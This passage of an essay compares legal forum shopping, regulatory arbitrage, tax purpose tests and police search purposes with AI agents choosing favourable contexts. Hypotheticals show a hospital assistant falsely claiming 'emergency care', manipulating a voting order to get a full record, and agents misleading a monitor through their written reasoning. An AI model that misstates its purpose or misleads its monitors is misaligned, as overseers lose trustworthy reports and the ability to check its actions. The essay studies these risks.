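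Kennedy reasoned that the transfer gave the Ferenses no new legal advantage, because they could have stayed in Mississippi and used the six-year limit there. Deere lost only the benefit of making them litigate somewhere inconvenient. He also wanted to avoid a rule that depended on who had requested the transfer, since both sides might request it, or the court might order it on its own. He acknowledged that the result might seem to reward manipulative conduct, but he saw no better alternative.

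Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, called the Mississippi court "a way station en route to suit in the Pennsylvania federal court". He argued that the Ferenses, who wanted a trial in Pennsylvania, had used a federal court there to get a different law from the one a Pennsylvania state court would apply, which *Erie* and *Klaxon* were supposed to prevent. He would have made plaintiffs choose between the distant court's law and the convenient courtroom. The majority's rule, he wrote, let a plaintiff "have his cake and eat it too". He also predicted that more people would file in inconvenient courts now that they could leave so easily.

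The model helps explain this disagreement. Using Mississippi's longer limit had a cost, *k*(*c*), mostly that of holding a trial far from the witnesses. The transfer removed most of that cost but kept the limit. Kennedy was right about plaintiffs like the Ferenses, who he thought would have accepted the full cost and gone to trial in Mississippi. For them, the transfer changed only the location. Scalia's prediction concerns plaintiffs whose claims were too small to justify a distant trial. Lowering *k*(*c*) makes forum shopping worthwhile for them too.

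The majority's rule fixes the governing law when the plaintiff files, so neither side can change it by moving the case. In *Van Dusen* the rule stopped the defendants from changing the law to the plaintiffs' disadvantage, but in *Ferens* the plaintiffs had already picked the law they wanted before the rule took effect. Fixing a context after a party has chosen it preserves any advantage the choice gave. If a hospital forbade its assistant to change the stated purpose of a request after submitting it, an assistant that had falsely entered "emergency care" would keep the looser threshold. To prevent shopping, the hospital would have to fix the purpose before the assistant knew which one would give it the looser threshold.

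### The case for forum shopping

At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice asked the Ferenses' lawyer, Richard Tucker, whether he had filed in Mississippi to get its time limit (transcript of *Ferens v. John Deere Company*, 1989). Tucker replied that there was "no question about that", and described filing in a proper court as his duty to his clients.

This is a strong defence. Congress gave plaintiffs a broad choice of courts, and a lawyer who knowingly filed only where a client's claim had expired would have served that client badly. The Ferenses made no false statement about the accident or about Deere's business in Mississippi. They used an option the law gave them, like the married couple who choose the cheaper way to file their taxes. Advisers make a similar argument when they help a company choose the legal category of a transaction. Defendants can also challenge the court's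 authority or ask for a transfer.

The defence is weaker for judge shopping. Congress let plaintiffs choose among places, and court divisions are supposed to spare people a long journey. Texas has lawyers and offices in its large cities, and its lawyers did not tell Judge Tipton that Victoria was convenient. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* nevertheless predicts that judge shopping will continue because plaintiffs benefit so much from it, and suggests that the only realistic solution may be to give both parties some choice.

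### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

A plaintiff who picks the court usually still faces an opponent. Deere didn't oppose the transfer, but it contested the time limit all the way to the Supreme Court. Court filings are also generally public, which made it possible to count Texas's suits and quote its lawyers. And judges are independent of the parties, so a plaintiff who chooses one may still lose, or the judge may send the case to Washington.

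A case from June 2026 shows why having an opposing party matters. Texas sued the Justice Department in O'Connor's single-judge division to overturn a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely. The department agreed with Texas, and 68 minutes after the filing they jointly asked for a ruling. O'Connor granted much of what they wanted 278 minutes after the case began, and barred future administrations from reissuing the rule unless a statute expressly allowed it. Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours* quotes law professor Monica Haymond, who pointed out that such decisions can stand because no opposing party exists to appeal.

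An AI agent may have none of these checks. A reasoning model that assumes its user is a security tester both proposes the context and accepts it, usually with nobody to argue the other side. Its written reasoning may be the only record of the choice, and may omit the real reason for it. A separate AI monitor is closer to an independent judge, but the agent's account can mislead the monitor, as Mythos 5's did.

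## Choosing the legal category of a transaction

Even when a company can't choose its judge, it can often choose the legal category of its transaction. It can raise money by selling shares or by borrowing, and it can have work done by employees or by contractors. When two forms have nearly the same economic effect but different legal consequences, the company's advisers will compare those consequences before choosing. This practice is known as regulatory arbitrage, which Victor Fleischer, an American tax scholar, defined in 2010 as manipulating a deal's structure to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment.

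*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would be best governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. This is jurisdictional arbitrage, which resembles forum shopping. In categorical arbitrage, the company stays under the same law but moves its deal from one legal category to another. The hospital assistant does something similar when it enters "emergency care" for a billing audit, but a company usually changes the deal's terms or paperwork until the new category truthfully applies.

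### Debt for the tax office, equity for the bank regulator

Trust preferred securities gave American bank holding companies the benefits of two categories at once. The securities were debt for tax purposes, but under bank capital rules they counted largely as equity, the money that owners put into a business.

US tax law and bank capital rules distinguish debt from equity for different reasons. US tax law taxes a company's profit. Interest paid to lenders is a cost of earning that profit, so the company can deduct it, but dividends are a share of the profit itself, so it generally can't deduct them. Bank regulators care about how much a bank can lose before it fails to repay its depositors, so they require it to hold capital, funding it generally doesn't have to repay. The highest grade, Tier 1, consists mostly of common shares.

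GAO's *Hybrid Capital Instruments and Small Institution Access to Capital* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the securities worked:

1. The holding company set up a trust, which sold preferred securities to investors.
2. The trust lent the proceeds to the holding company in return for a note that lasted at least 30 years and ranked behind the company's other debts.
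3. The company paid interest on the note and deducted it from its taxable profit.
4. The trust passed the interest on to the investors as dividends.

Suppose the investors received $8 million a year. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, the deduction would have saved the company $2.8 million a year in tax. The company would not have received this deduction if it had paid the same amount to shareholders.

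In 1996 the Federal Reserve began letting holding companies count a limited amount of trust preferred securities as Tier 1 capital, although regulators never let the banks themselves do so. By the end of 2010, hybrid instruments, mostly trust preferred securities, made up $157 billion, or 13%, of holding companies' Tier 1 capital.

The securities absorbed losses less well than shares because the company eventually had to repay them. It could defer payments for at least five years, but after that a missed payment was a default. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 excluded newly issued securities of this kind from Tier 1 capital for all but the smallest holding companies.

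Nearly every bank holding company could have used trust preferred securities, but hundreds never did. Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2015), in *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?*, studied 857 holding companies to find out why. They reasoned that the securities would benefit only a bank that wanted to take more risk than the capital rules allowed, since a bank with plenty of spare capital could get the same tax deduction by replacing some of its shares with ordinary debt. As they predicted, banks with less spare capital were more likely to use the securities.

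Their data also provide a real-world version of the test for context shopping, which is whether the agent would have chosen the same category if its threshold had been strict. A holding company could have issued deeply subordinated debt directly, with nearly the same economic effect and the same tax deduction, but without the favourable capital treatment. More than 85% of the companies never issued such debt outside a trust preferred deal, so most of them seem to have wanted the capital treatment.

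Banks with more of these securities had lower returns during the crisis and were more likely to need government money. This doesn't show how much harm the securities did by themselves, because the banks that chose them were already more inclined to take risks.

### The law of two prices

Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate the opportunity it exploits. If gold costs less in one city than in another, traders buy it where it's cheaper and sell it where it's more expensive until the prices almost meet. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect, because trading can't remove a difference that comes from the rules.

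In his example, a financial institution owns a share worth $100 and must hold extra capital against it at a cost of 1%, which brings the total cost to $101. A derivative contract with the same gains and losses has a capital cost of only 0.5%, so the same position costs $100.50. The 50-cent difference in regulatory cost will remain until a regulator changes one of the charges, however many institutions switch to the derivative.

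In the terms of the small model, shopping for a loose threshold does not tighten it. Partnoy concedes that if everyone switched, only one price would be left, but then the stricter rule would apply to nobody. He thinks this rarely happens because people differ in their morals, information and expectations of punishment.

Whether switching a transaction's legal category does harm depends on whether the rule it avoids is a good one. Exchange-traded funds, for example, grew partly because the rules for mutual funds were costly. If those rules were too strict, investors gained from the alternative. But if a capital charge correctly reflects the danger a bank's failure poses to others, avoiding the charge leaves them to bear that danger.

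### What keeps arbitrage limited

Fleischer identified five constraints on regulatory arbitrage. Anti-avoidance laws may deny the benefit of the arbitrage, and a more complicated deal costs more to negotiate and monitor. Lawyers may refuse to risk their reputations or have moral objections, and a company may need politicians' goodwill later. According to Pollman, Fleischer considered the professional and ethical constraints almost trivial in practice. In his abstract, he wrote that rich and well-advised people avoid burdens that everyone else bears.

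Pollman adds the loss of what she calls social licence, the public's acceptance of a business. Uber, the ride-hailing company, saved money by classifying its drivers as contractors instead of employees. In 2017, after several scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew its licence, partly because Uber companies had used software called Greyball to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal in 2018 after agreeing to closer oversight. Its treatment of drivers was only one of many grievances, so the case doesn't show that Uber would have lost its licence for arbitrage alone. Pollman notes that this constraint works only if the public can see what a company is doing, and people can boycott a ride-hailing app much more easily than a subordinated note.

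A company that chooses a jurisdiction for one of its laws also becomes subject to others. Facebook managed most of its users' data from Ireland, where corporate taxes were low, but that put the data under European privacy law. Just before stricter privacy rules took effect, it changed its terms so that its US headquarters would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. It thus kept much of the legal treatment it wanted and avoided some of what it didn't. A company may also gain more from getting a rule changed than from avoiding it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, Pollman gives the example of Bird, an electric scooter company that lobbied cities for new rules because operating only where the law already favoured it would have limited its growth.

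Most of these constraints raise *k*(*c*), the cost of reaching a looser context. They deter companies with little to gain, but a company that stands to save billions can afford the legal fees.

### When two categories are better than one

The same security can be debt under one legal regime and equity under another. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, argues that such an inconsistency is not necessarily a problem, because regimes with different goals may need to classify a transaction differently. In much of the United States, for example, a 17-year-old is old enough to drive alone but too young to vote, which does not mean that traffic law and election law contradict each other. But Cauble says an inconsistency can also arise because at least one regime has classified the transaction wrongly, in which case its regulator should reconsider.

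On this view, the problem with trust preferred securities was that they counted as capital, not that tax and capital rules classified them differently. Treating them as debt for tax was reasonable, since the company paid interest and had to repay the principal. Those same obligations made them a poor substitute for shares as a buffer against losses. The mistake wasn't entirely innocent. Allen (2013) points out in *Let's Talk About Tax* that banks often successfully petitioned regulators to accept such hybrids as capital. A bank that helps set a category's threshold and then chooses that category has more control than the model assumed.

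Regulators could instead reduce the reward for arbitrage. *Containing Systemic Risk by Taxing Banks Properly* proposes removing the tax disadvantage of equity that a bank holds above the regulatory minimum. Banks would then have less reason to disguise debt as equity, and governments would lose little revenue.

Making all the rules the same would remove the opportunity to shop for a favorable one, as *Erie* did for federal and state courts in the same state. But according to a Jotwell review of Annelise Riles's work on regulatory arbitrage, states that harmonize their rules give up differences worth defending. A tax office that adopted the bank regulator's definition of debt would measure profits badly.

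In *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011), the legal philosopher Leo Katz argues more generally that many loopholes are built into any system of rules that weighs several criteria. He uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. Such a system can behave like an election in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that the result depends on the order in which the options are voted on.

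To see how this could happen at the hospital, suppose it can answer a request for information in three ways and ranks them by three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Spoken answer | Written summary | Full record |
| Clarity | Written summary | Full record | Spoken answer |
| Speed | Full record | Spoken answer | Written summary |

If the hospital compares two options at a time and picks the one that is better on two of three criteria, the spoken answer beats the summary, the summary beats the full record, and the full record beats the spoken answer. An assistant trying to get the full record can first propose a choice between the spoken answer and the summary, then offer the full record as an alternative to the winner, and it will get the record without saying anything false. The hospital could prevent this by always putting privacy first, but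 then it would have to accept a spoken answer even when a doctor needs a clear and complete one.

Jordan Barry, a law professor whom Pollman quotes, is more optimistic. He argues that lawmakers could eliminate regulatory arbitrage with rules that accurately track the economic substance of transactions. This would work where a rule relies on a poor proxy for what rulemakers care about, but not where they care about several conflicting things, as in the hospital's table.

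### The company that lasted six days

Courts can also refuse to accept a category that a transaction fits only on paper. The leading American case concerns Evelyn Gregory, who owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation. It held 1,000 valuable shares in another company, Monitor. If United had sold them and paid her the proceeds, United would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed a further tax on the dividend. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets out what she did instead:

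1. On September 18, 1928, she created a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
3. On September 24, she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and, after deducting a cost of $57,325.45, reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

The tax statute exempted shares that an owner received in a corporate "reorganization", and the transfer to Averill fit the statute's definition of that word exactly. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory, reasoning that every step had really taken place and that such a detailed statute left little room for inferences about purpose.

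Some earlier decisions favoured this approach. Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, criticized them in *Equity in the Administration of Federal Taxes*. One held that a device carried out through legal forms was not subject to legal censure, which Jackson thought had "given comfort to every tax trickster since". In another, Justice Holmes reasoned that every case falls either inside or outside a legal limit, and that someone who stays inside it may take full advantage of what the law allows.

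In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Judge Learned Hand (1934) reversed the Board's decision. He agreed that anyone may arrange his affairs to keep his taxes as low as possible, and wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes." Fuller, in *The Intent to Avoid Tax*, considers this passage probably the most quoted in tax literature, and notes that those who quote it usually add that the taxpayer lost. Hand held that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that businesses could combine or divide without an immediate tax bill, but Averill had no business and was never going to have one.

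The Supreme Court affirmed his decision. Both courts applied what lawyers call substance over form, asking whether what had happened was the kind of thing Congress meant to exempt. This is easily mistaken for a test of motive, but the courts set aside Gregory's wish to save tax and said it would not have mattered if she had really reorganized a business. The case was clear mainly because the company existed for six days and did nothing but pass on some shares.

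This approach depends on judges identifying the purpose of the rule correctly. According to Polito (2014), Hand's decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* rested on the assumption that corporate profits were normally taxed twice, once in the company and once in the investor's hands. A judge who thought Congress had no settled commitment to taxing them twice might have been less willing to read a business-purpose requirement into the statute.

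### Treaty shopping and the principal purpose test

Many countries tax dividends and interest paid abroad, but reduce the rate by treaty for residents of a partner country. In treaty shopping, an investor from a third country sets up a company in the partner country to get the lower rate. Suppose country A taxes outgoing dividends at 25%, but at 5% if they go to residents of country B. An investor in country C who routes $100 million of dividends through a company in B saves $20 million if B doesn't tax the money.

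The principal purpose test is now the most common treaty rule against this practice. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, put it in its model tax treaty in 2017, and many governments added it to their existing treaties through a convention signed the same year. It works in four steps:

1. The tax authority identifies the treaty benefit, in this case the lower rate.
2. It identifies the arrangement that led to the benefit, directly or indirectly.
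3. It considers whether, given all the relevant facts, it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement.
4. If so, it denies the benefit, unless it is established that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions.

The wording makes denial easier than a test of sole or dominant purpose would. The authority doesn't have to prove what the investor was thinking, only that its conclusion is reasonable. An investor with a good business reason can still fail if tax was another principal purpose. At the fourth step, the burden in practice shifts to the investor, though national procedure affects the details. Useful evidence includes advisers' letters and board minutes, whether the company in B has staff who make real decisions, how quickly it passes the money on, and whether anyone would have set it up without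 the treaty.

The fourth step protects people who respond to a treaty as its drafters hoped. In an example from the OECD's commentary, a manufacturer considers three similar countries for a new plant and picks the only one that has a tax treaty with its home country. The treaty clearly influenced the decision, but the manufacturer keeps the benefit because the investment is genuine and treaties exist partly to encourage such investment. Similarly, the ethics board in the earlier example would be glad that the researcher had removed the names from her data.

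Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. In *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg* (2021), American investors had placed a Canadian shale business under a Luxembourg company, which later sold it for a gain of more than C$380 million. A treaty exempted the gain from Canadian tax, but the government challenged the exemption under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule. The company conceded that it had restructured to avoid tax, so the government only had to show that the restructuring abused the treaty. Canada's Supreme Court ruled six to three that it did not, because Canada had knowingly offered the exemption to Luxembourg residents, including companies with few other ties to the country. Under the principal purpose test, the company would have had to show that the exemption was meant for investors like it.

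### Proof and uncertainty

Purpose tests work best against careless planners. If Gregory had kept Averill open for two years and had it make a few small loans, a court would have found it much harder to say the company had no business. Advisers who know the test can give a company an office, a part-time director and minutes that record commercial reasons. These cost money, which raises *k*(*c*), but they also make the evidence of purpose less reliable. Mixed motives cause the same trouble here as in the case of the physician who sent out an X-ray.

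Honest planners may not know for years whether an authority will accept their arrangement. A precise rule would help them, but it would also help people who want to avoid it. According to *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, the US tax authority in 1983 withdrew proposed regulations distinguishing debt from equity because it feared aggressive planners would find ways around them.

Partnoy accepts some uncertainty as useful. He objects to Fleischer's description of regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal", because usually nobody has ruled on a new kind of deal when the parties sign it. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, used special-purpose companies to keep liabilities off its accounts, which began as regulatory arbitrage and turned out to be fraud. Partnoy would ask whether a reasonable person, at the time of the deal, would have expected regulators to treat it favourably. He also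 reports the law professor Urska Velikonja's suggestion that a firm seeking favourable treatment should have to show that its reading of the rules was reasonable. This would put the burden on the party that knows most about the deal, but it would also favour firms that can afford a long legal opinion in advance.

### How much detection is enough

A purpose test can deter misdescription without catching every case. Suppose a company gains 10 by misdescribing a transaction. If the authority detects this, the company loses the gain and pays a penalty of 30. With a probability of detection *p*, its expected return is

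10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*.

The expected gain from misdescription is zero when the probability of detection, *p*, is 25%, and negative when *p* is higher. More generally, for a gain *g* and a penalty *F*, the break-even probability is *g*/(*g* + *F*). If the company kept the gain even when detected and paid only the penalty, misdescription would be unprofitable only if *p* exceeded 33%.

A transaction counts as detected here only if the authority can prove its true purpose. An authority that examines half of all such transactions but can prove the true purpose in only 40% of those has an effective detection rate of 20%. At that rate, the company expects to gain 2, and only a penalty above 40 would deter it. Real penalties can be far too low. Partnoy cites a study of companies that bribed foreign officials, which found that American sanctions would have to be about 22 times higher to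 make the bribes unprofitable.

Raising the penalty can also deter honest companies. Suppose a company gains 10 from a genuine arrangement, but there is a 10% chance that the authority will misjudge its purpose, in which case the company loses the gain and pays the penalty. It expects to gain 6 if the penalty is 30 but to lose 1 if the penalty is 100, so the higher penalty will make it abandon an arrangement that the rule was supposed to permit. More accurate investigations would deter dishonest companies without deterring honest ones, but they cost the authority more than raising the penalty does.

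An optimizer will also look for the structure that is hardest to detect. If three structures each offer a gain of 10 and are detected 40%, 30% and 15% of the time, the average detection rate is about 28%, which would deter a company that picked one at random. A company that compares them will choose the third and expect to gain 4.

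## Choosing the stated purpose of a search

Tax authorities investigate a company's purpose when that purpose would entitle it to a lower tax. American courts also investigate the purpose of some police searches, because it can determine how much evidence the police need. For most purposes, the police need a reason to suspect the person they search, but for a few they need no evidence against that person. Police who can choose their stated purpose can therefore choose how much evidence they need, which makes search law the closest legal match for context shopping.

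### Searches without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. A search or stop is usually unreasonable without individualized suspicion, meaning some reason to suspect that specific person of wrongdoing. An officer needs specific grounds for suspicion to stop someone briefly, probable cause (a fair probability that the person has committed a crime) to arrest them, and normally a judge's warrant as well to search their home.

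Courts relax these requirements for programmes that serve "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement". A public school may test its athletes for drugs at random, and railways may test train crews after a serious accident, without suspecting any particular pupil or crew member. Such programmes aim to prevent injuries, and waiting for suspicion could defeat that aim, since a driver who has taken drugs may show no sign of it until his train crashes. But the need must be real. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that made candidates for state office take a drug test, because Georgia had no evidence of a drug problem among its politicians.

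In the small model, *d*(*a*) is how far a search or stop intrudes on someone the police have no particular reason to suspect. The threshold is close to zero when the purpose is ordinary crime control, but high enough to permit a short stop when the purpose is road safety.

### Two kinds of checkpoint

In *Michigan Dept. of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld roadblocks at which officers looked for drunk drivers. Michigan had operated only one roadblock under the programme by then. 126 vehicles passed through it, with an average delay of 25 seconds, and officers arrested two drivers for drunk driving. The Court found the stops reasonable because the danger of drunk driving outweighed the slight intrusion on each motorist.

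Indianapolis tried something similar against drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) describes six roadblocks that the city ran between August and November 1998. Officers stopped a predetermined number of cars, checked each driver's licence and registration, looked for signs of impairment, and walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. The average stop lasted two to three minutes. Officers stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 motorists, 55 for drug crimes and 49 for other offences.

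About 9% of the Indianapolis stops led to an arrest, compared with 1.6% in Michigan. Michigan's two arrests are too few for a reliable rate, but the Indianapolis drug checkpoints were clearly no less effective at finding offenders. The Court still struck them down, six to three, because their primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. It had never approved a checkpoint programme with that purpose.

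The city replied that the Michigan police had also wanted to arrest people. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted this but said that describing purposes at such a "high level of generality" would let the police justify a roadblock for almost any purpose. "Catching offenders" and "getting drunk drivers off the road" were both true of the Michigan roadblocks, so the Court had to decide which description was relevant. It chose the narrower one, which identified an immediate danger on the road.

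Indianapolis also pointed out that its officers checked licences and looked for drunk drivers. The Court held that these secondary purposes did not justify the checkpoints, since otherwise the police could set up a checkpoint for any reason and add a licence check. A court must therefore identify the programme's primary purpose. It asks what the city set out to do with the programme as a whole and does not "probe the minds of individual officers". The Court said an emergency could still justify a roadblock, for example to stop an imminent terrorist attack or catch a dangerous fugitive likely to take a particular road.

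### If the city had changed its signs

The purpose of the Indianapolis checkpoints was easy to prove. Lighted signs announced a "narcotics checkpoint", the police chief's written orders used similar language, and the city conceded it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that if the police had "assigned a different purpose" to the same stops, the programme might well have been valid, even though nothing would have changed for the motorists. He thought that the Fourth Amendment should protect people from what officers do to them, whatever a city council hoped to achieve, and that the 49 arrests unrelated to drugs showed that the roadblocks served legitimate interests. He also feared that police forces could never be sure a roadblock was lawful, since someone might later accuse them of having a hidden purpose. Mulligan likewise argues in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond*, a commentary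 on the case, that the earlier roadblock decisions should have settled it in the city's favour.

The dissent identified a weakness in the ruling. The majority expressly left open whether a city may run a checkpoint mainly to check licences or sobriety, with drug detection as a secondary purpose. A well-advised city could replace its narcotics signs with road safety signs and continue to use a drug-detection dog.

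But a court can look beyond the signs to how the checkpoints were run. The Indianapolis police generally operated them in daylight, at sites chosen partly by area crime statistics. A city that mainly wanted to catch drunk drivers would probably have chosen nights and weekends. The dog contributed nothing to checking licences, so under Tschantz and colleagues' redundancy test it was not there for that purpose. To make road safety convincing as the primary purpose, the city would have had to change the hours and locations and perhaps leave the dog behind, which would have made the checkpoints worse at finding drugs. Like the researcher who removes names from her data, it would then have changed what it did as well as the purpose it stated.

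The evidence is less clear about what Indianapolis would have done without its interest in drugs. Rehnquist called it speculative to conclude that the police would not have operated the same roadblocks. The city had not tried running roadblocks without that interest, and the checkpoints' design suggests only that it would have run them differently.

Rehnquist's broader claim was that purpose has no bearing on anything that matters to a stopped motorist. This is true of a single stop, since losing three minutes to a drug checkpoint is no worse than losing three minutes to a sobriety checkpoint. But purpose also affects the number of stops. Suppose a commuter passes one road-safety checkpoint a year. If the police could set up another for each of 19 kinds of crime, she would lose an hour a year instead of three minutes. The majority worried that such stops would become "a routine part of American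 life".

Justice Thomas dissented for a different reason. He doubted that the Court should ever have allowed roadblocks without suspicion, but nobody had asked it to overrule the cases that allowed them. If the Court had overruled them, a city could not have claimed a purpose with a looser standard.

### A hospital that worked with the police

Four months after *Edmond*, the Court considered a programme with a more sympathetic purpose. In the late 1980s, staff at a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, became concerned about cocaine use among pregnant patients. They agreed with the police and the local prosecutor to test the urine of women who met certain criteria, such as having had no prenatal care. According to an Oxford University Press summary of the case, the hospital referred women who tested positive to a clinic, and the police arrested those who did not accept treatment.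 Crystal Ferguson and nine other women sued. An appeals court upheld the tests as serving a special need, the health of mothers and children.

In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It assumed that the women had not given informed consent and distinguished the hospital's tests from the drug tests in earlier special-needs cases. In those cases, people knew what the tests were for, and safeguards limited who could see the results. The Charleston hospital gave its results to the police. Justice Stevens accepted that the ultimate goal may have been to get women into treatment, but said the immediate objective was to collect evidence for law enforcement, so that the threat of arrest could be used to persuade them. He reasoned that law enforcement always serves some wider social good, so a rule based only on ultimate goals would permit almost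 any search.

Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but not with this distinction, pointing out that the earlier cases had also relied on ultimate goals, such as preventing train crashes. His objection has some force, because choosing between an immediate and an ultimate goal still means choosing between true descriptions. Where the results go is a more reliable guide. A court can find out whether a hospital sends its laboratory reports to the police without deciding whether the nurses cared more about health or punishment.

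### When an officer's motive does not matter

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court had refused to consider motive. Plain-clothes officers looking for drug offences in Washington, D.C., saw a truck wait at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds, turn without signalling and drive off too fast. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic offences were a pretext. The Court ruled unanimously that this made no difference, because the officers had probable cause to believe the driver had broken traffic law.

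*Edmond* explains how these decisions fit together. The officers in *Whren* had met the ordinary standard by observing an offence, so they could stop the truck whatever they hoped to find. In Indianapolis, the police had no evidence against any of the 1,161 drivers, so only the purpose of the programme could justify stopping them. Courts therefore need to examine purpose only when it is the reason for relaxing the standard, which saves them from investigating motives that would not change the outcome. Tax courts similarly disregard a wish to save tax when a reorganization is genuine.

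The principle works well only if the ordinary standard is hard to meet. Traffic codes are so detailed that an officer who follows a car for long enough will probably see a violation. If a driver has an independent 10% chance of committing a violation in each mile, an officer who follows her for ten miles has about a 65% chance of getting a reason to stop her. The defendants in *Whren* argued along these lines, and the Court answered that it knew of no principle for deciding when a law had become so broad that breaking it should no longer justify a stop. It added that a driver whom the police single out because of race can rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That remedy requires her to prove the officer's motive, which is irrelevant under the Fourth Amendment rule.

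### From "the purpose" to "a significant purpose"

Foreign-intelligence surveillance shows what happens when lawmakers change how much of an investigator's purpose must be gathering foreign intelligence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government applies to a special court for permission to monitor someone inside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or other facility to be monitored. An ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause about a specific crime, and investigators usually have to tell the target afterwards. FISA can therefore be easier to use for an investigator who has little evidence of a particular crime.

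The original Act limited this route by requiring a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. Courts read this as the primary purpose. They had already applied that test to David Truong, who had passed American government documents to Vietnam, in a case that arose before the Act took effect. The government had tapped his phone and bugged his apartment without a warrant. The courts admitted the evidence collected up to July 20, 1977, when the investigation became primarily criminal, and excluded what came later.

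To avoid losing evidence in this way, the Justice Department restricted contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors. These restrictions became known as "the wall". In August 2001, FBI officials who misunderstood the rules kept criminal investigators out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack an airliner two weeks later.

In October 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act replaced "the purpose" with "a significant purpose" in FISA. The administration had asked for the weaker "a purpose". Suppose the FBI is investigating an engineer who sells designs to a foreign government, and its main aim is to put him in prison. Under the primary-purpose reading, the FBI would have needed an ordinary criminal wiretap. Under the new wording, it could use FISA as long as it also had a significant interest in learning what his foreign contacts wanted.

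The special court tried to keep part of the wall by forbidding prosecutors to direct FISA surveillance. It had reason to be wary, since in 2000 the government had admitted errors in about 75 applications, including false statements about whether targets were under criminal investigation. The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which sided with it in its first decision, *In re Sealed Case* (2002). The court of review held that the significant-purpose test is met as long as the government has a realistic option other than prosecution for dealing with a foreign agent. The government still could not use FISA if its only aim was to prosecute past crimes, or to investigate crimes unconnected with foreign intelligence.

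The court of review also doubted that the old distinction made sense, because prosecuting a spy is one way to stop him spying. This is a good argument for letting investigators and prosecutors work together, but it doesn't justify giving a prosecutor the easier standard for a case that is mainly about punishment.

The decision relied partly on *Edmond*. The court of review distinguished FISA's overall purpose, protecting the country from foreign spies and terrorists, from ordinary crime control. Looking at the whole programme had exposed the purpose of the Indianapolis roadblocks, but here it made the purpose of each application less important. Judges were also to assess that purpose from what the certifying official had written, without inquiring into how the investigation began or who was running it, so there was little scrutiny of the purpose that relaxed the standard.

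FISA also requires a judge to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, whatever the purpose of the search. An official cannot meet this requirement by redescribing the investigation, so it limits how far the 2001 change could open the Act to ordinary criminal cases.

### Searching messages the government already has

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removed that safeguard for foreigners abroad. It let intelligence agencies target them without an individual court order, as long as a significant purpose of the collection was to gather foreign intelligence. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect those messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's name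 or email address without a warrant.

A message collected for one purpose may later be searched for another. European rules on purpose limitation for personal data are meant to control this change. Congress addressed it when it renewed Section 702 in 2024, by requiring the FBI to prohibit searches "solely designed to find and extract evidence of criminal activity", with exceptions for threats to life and for duties to preserve or disclose evidence in court cases.

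The word "solely" matters. Purposes don't come in measurable shares, but if they did, the three rules would require roughly the following:

| Rule | Wording | Share of purpose that must be foreign intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| FISA surveillance before 2001 | "The purpose", read as the primary purpose | More than half |
| FISA surveillance since 2001 | "A significant purpose" | A smaller share that the law does not specify |
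| FBI searches of Section 702 data since 2024 | Not "solely" for evidence of crime | Any share above zero |

An agent investigating a fraud could satisfy the third wording if he also hoped to learn something about a foreign government. The FBI's rules also require the search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, so hope alone is not enough. But officials inside the FBI approve the searches, and no judge tests the agent's account beforehand.

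FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In their annual report, the intelligence agencies called this increase of about 34% slight. The earlier decline suggests that closer supervision discouraged many searches, but it does not show how many of the remaining ones really served foreign intelligence.

Some judges want more than internal approval. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching Section 702 data about Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident convicted of supporting terrorism. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules in force at the time. Her decision does not bind other courts.

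### What Congress did in 2026

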